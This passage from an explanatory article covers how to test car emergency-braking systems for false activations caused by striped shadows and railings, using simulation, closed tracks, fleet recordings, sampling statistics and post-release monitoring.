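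**In simulation**, the car should approach the pattern normally. The American false-activation tests control the car's speed and direction for the last five seconds, which is 111 metres at 80 km/h, whereas the simulated cars in the LanEvil++ tests started only 5 to 10 metres from the pattern. The tester compares the braking with that in the paired scene and records both the peak braking and the total speed lost, because a long, gentle slowdown can matter as much as a short, hard one. Recording exactly when the error starts and ends also helps engineers see whether the tracker should have removed it.

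**On a closed track**, testers can imitate a shadow cheaply with printed film on the road. This works for a car that has only cameras, but film may reflect lidar pulses differently from asphalt, so a car with lidar needs a real shadow, cast by a railing in sunlight. If each run takes three minutes and the shadow has the right angle for an hour a day, the team gets 20 runs a day, and 3,000 runs would take 150 clear days. The track is therefore better suited to repeating a few dozen of the worst scenes from the simulation, with the lidar on and then off to see how much it helps.

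**Fleet recordings** contain striped patterns in the proportions found on real roads, including faded, broken and partly hidden ones that nobody would build on a test track. Testers run the new software on old recordings and count the false objects it detects. The recording does not change when the software commands braking, so from that moment the video no longer shows what the car would have seen. The recordings are still good evidence of how often errors begin.

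### Looking for the worst case and sampling ordinary roads

A search like the one that produced the school-bus bars can also look for the everyday pattern that causes the most errors in a car's vision system. The search should stay within the ranges measured on real roads, because otherwise it will end up with a pattern that no real railing could produce.

Suppose one striped scene in a million makes a car brake. A search guided by near misses might find such a scene after 5,000 trials. A random sample of 5,000 scenes would miss it 99.5% of the time. Engineers who want to find and repair faults therefore need the search. But they would get the same result from the search if the fault occurred in one scene in a thousand, so only a random sample can show how often drivers would meet the fault.

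Testers can use the results of a search to improve the sample. Suppose a search finds errors with barred shadows on bends in low sun, and the road images show that these make up 1% of striped scenes. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 30 of them. The testers can instead take 3,000 scenes from this group and another 3,000 from the rest, then weight the results by how common each group is. If the car makes 15 errors in the 3,000 scenes from the rare group, its error rate there is 0.5%. This adds 1% × 0.5%, or one error in 20,000 striped scenes, to the overall rate.

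### How many passes are enough

If a car has a chance p of making an error each time it passes a striped pattern, and the passes are independent, the chance of no errors in n passes is

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.0497, or about 5%. So a car with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would complete 3,000 passes without an error at most about 5% of the time. This is what "95% confidence" means when we say, after 3,000 clean passes, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n clean passes, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3 ÷ n.

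Under a limit of 1 error in 1,000, a car that meets ten such patterns a day could still make an error every 100 days. A fleet of 3,000 such cars could make 30 errors a day.

| Clean, independent passes | Error rate could still be as high as | Time between errors at ten patterns a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 years |
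| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 27 years |

A single error in 3,000 passes raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1 in 630. To bring it back to 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 4,740 passes in total, with no second error. They have to decide the number of passes in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they continue only until the result looks good.

By the same arithmetic, a short track test reveals little about how often errors occur. Seven runs without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 35%. NHTSA ran most scenes five to seven times in its own research on emergency braking. Fiat Chrysler asked why some cars avoided the obstacle on some runs but not on others, and the agency replied that makers had not designed those cars to meet the new requirements. It decided that a car fails the standard if it fails one run. Even under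 this strict rule, a car that brakes needlessly one time in 20 would pass a single run 95% of the time.

#### Why one fence does not count 3,000 times

The formula assumes that each pass is independent of the others. Passing the same fence repeatedly breaks this assumption. If one fence in 100 makes a car brake on every pass and the other 99 never do, a tester who picks a fence at random and drives past it 3,000 times has a 99% chance of recording no errors. The formula would then give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the error rate, although the true rate across all fences is 1 in 100.

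Real fences lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence, since the light, the speed and the car's position vary from pass to pass. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of passes:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of passes of each fence. The correlation r is 0 if passes of the same fence are unrelated, and 1 if they always give the same result. With 60 fences, 50 passes of each and r = 0.5, the 3,000 passes are worth 3,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 118. The limit on the error rate is then about 1 in 40.

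The value of r cannot be estimated from a test with no errors, because every pass gave the same result. The cautious choice is to assume r = 1 and count only the 60 fences, which puts the limit at about 1 in 20. Video frames are even less independent than passes (see the frame-count example), so 3,000 frames of one approach count as no more than one pass.

Driving past the same fence repeatedly is still useful for finding out when that fence causes errors. But estimating how often stripes cause errors requires thousands of different fences and shadows, and only fleet recordings or simulation can supply that many.

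### Whether simulated stripes are good enough

Simulation makes it easy to produce large samples, but a simulated shadow can differ from a real one in ways that people overlook but that may affect a network's output. For example, the sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the edge of a real shadow gets softer the farther it falls from the object. With the sun 30 degrees high, light passing the top of a one-metre railing travels two metres to the road, where the edge of the shadow is about 1.9 centimetres wide. The shadow of a bar two centimetres thick therefore has almost no fully dark strip, while a simple simulator may draw it as a sharp black line.

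That simulator would probably exaggerate the danger from the top of the railing. It could also understate the danger, since a real camera adds glare, noise and compression that the simulator leaves out. The lane detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on real photographs lost more accuracy under shadows than a smaller version of it did in simulation.

The best way to check a simulator is to rebuild real scenes in it and run the same software on both. Overall agreement is a misleading measure when errors are rare. If a car makes 10 errors in 1,000 real scenes and 10 in their simulated copies, but never in the same scene, the two sets agree on 980 scenes, or 98%. The number of real errors that the simulator reproduced is more informative, and here it is zero. Confidence scores also help, because every scene has one even if the car makes no error. If the scores rise and fall together across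 real and simulated scenes, the simulator can at least rank patterns by how much trouble they cause.

Newer simulators narrow the gap by generating the images with AI. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, released in 2025, takes a rough scene, described by outlines and distances, and produces realistic video of it. A tester can use such a tool to show one railing in hundreds of scenes with different weather and road surfaces. But the generator may drop a bar or blur two together, which changes the pattern being tested, so the tester has to measure the period and contrast again in the finished images. A generator trained on ordinary driving footage may also draw rare patterns poorly, and those are the patterns missing from the fleet recordings.

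A simulation can show which patterns are worth testing on a track and how much a software change helps. But an error rate for real roads should come from real images, unless the company has shown that its simulator reproduces the errors that stripes cause in real images.

### Patterns that nobody listed

Mitsubishi's objection to paperwork applies equally to any list of test patterns, because roads change and new kinds of fence get built. Makers could also train their systems on exactly the patterns in a published list, as ASC warned. Regulators can reduce this second problem by publishing ranges instead of fixed patterns and choosing the exact pattern on the day of the test. The American standard already lets testers choose any speed within a range in its tests for stopping behind another vehicle, but its tests for false activation use only 80 km/h.

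No range will cover everything, however, so the company also has to watch how its cars behave after sale.

#### What cars should record

NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever emergency braking reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h. Several safety groups and suppliers supported the idea, and ZF suggested recording how the system had classified whatever it detected. The parts maker Bosch objected that recorded data cannot show whether a decision to brake was reasonable. Volkswagen said that investigators would usually need camera images to judge that, and that most current cars lack the processing power and storage to keep them. NHTSA left the requirement out, but said that when it opens an investigation, it could ask for data that makers already collect.

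Volkswagen's point about images is right for stripes, because nobody can tell a shadow from a box using a record that contains only "stationary object, 30 metres". The amount of data need not be large, since ten seconds of compressed video at 8 megabits a second takes up 10 megabytes. The harder part for an older car is keeping the last few seconds of video in memory at all times, so that they are available when it brakes.

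The 20 km/h trigger would also have missed the milder Tesla slowdowns, which reduced speed by only 10 mph (16 km/h). A better sign of a false alarm is the driver pressing the accelerator just after the car brakes by itself. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, but its software can save a clip when the camera detects a nearby obstacle where lidar measures flat road, or when the car brakes and then drives through the spot where it detected the obstacle.

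To turn these clips into a rate, the company needs to know how many striped patterns the cars passed without braking. A small program on the car could count them and upload one number a day, without any images. The program will miss some patterns, but people can estimate how many by checking a random sample of its work.

#### Estimating what is still missing

Engineers can also use the recordings to estimate how incomplete the list is. Suppose a fleet records 400 false alarms and the engineers sort them into 60 causes, 20 of which have occurred only once. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next false alarm will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen once by the number of false alarms. Here that is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. If the estimate stays at 5% as the fleet records more false alarms, the list is still far from complete. The estimate depends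 on how finely the engineers divide the causes, and it assumes that the fleet keeps driving on similar roads.

Software can look for unfamiliar scenes before they cause an error, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The confidence score is a poor tool for this, as the photographs in ImageNet-O showed. An alternative is to use the raw scores before softmax turns them into percentages, for instance by adding up e^(raw score) over all labels and taking the logarithm. A low result suggests that the network has little evidence for any label. In the earlier three-label example, two images both got 99.7% for "bus", but their results are about 9 and about 20.

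This method may help with an unfamiliar hazard board, but it is less suited to common stripes. A network trained on thousands of striped shadows may treat one as familiar and still mistake it for a barrier. The method may also flag harmless roadside art. It is most useful for choosing which recordings people should look at first.

#### After each update

When a new pattern causes an error, testers vary it, pair it with a plain scene and run it through the four stages. They also have to repeat the older tests, because a software change that fixes one error can cause another. Strictly, 3,000 clean passes are evidence only about the software version tested. Tests with still images and simulation are cheap enough to repeat in full for each release, but track tests are not.

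Before a release, a company can run the new software on customers' cars without letting it control them, and record when it would have braked. This tests the software on many real roads at no risk to anyone. Like tests on old recordings, it can't show what would happen after the software's first wrong decision.

With monitoring, the first driver to meet a new pattern is also the first to be affected by any error it causes. This is probably acceptable if the car slows by a few kilometres per hour, but less so if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway. A company can limit the risk by releasing an update to a few hundred cars first, but that also limits what it can learn. If 300 cars each meet ten striped patterns a day, they make 3,000 passes in total, but the number of different patterns grows much more slowly because commuters drive past the same fences every morning.
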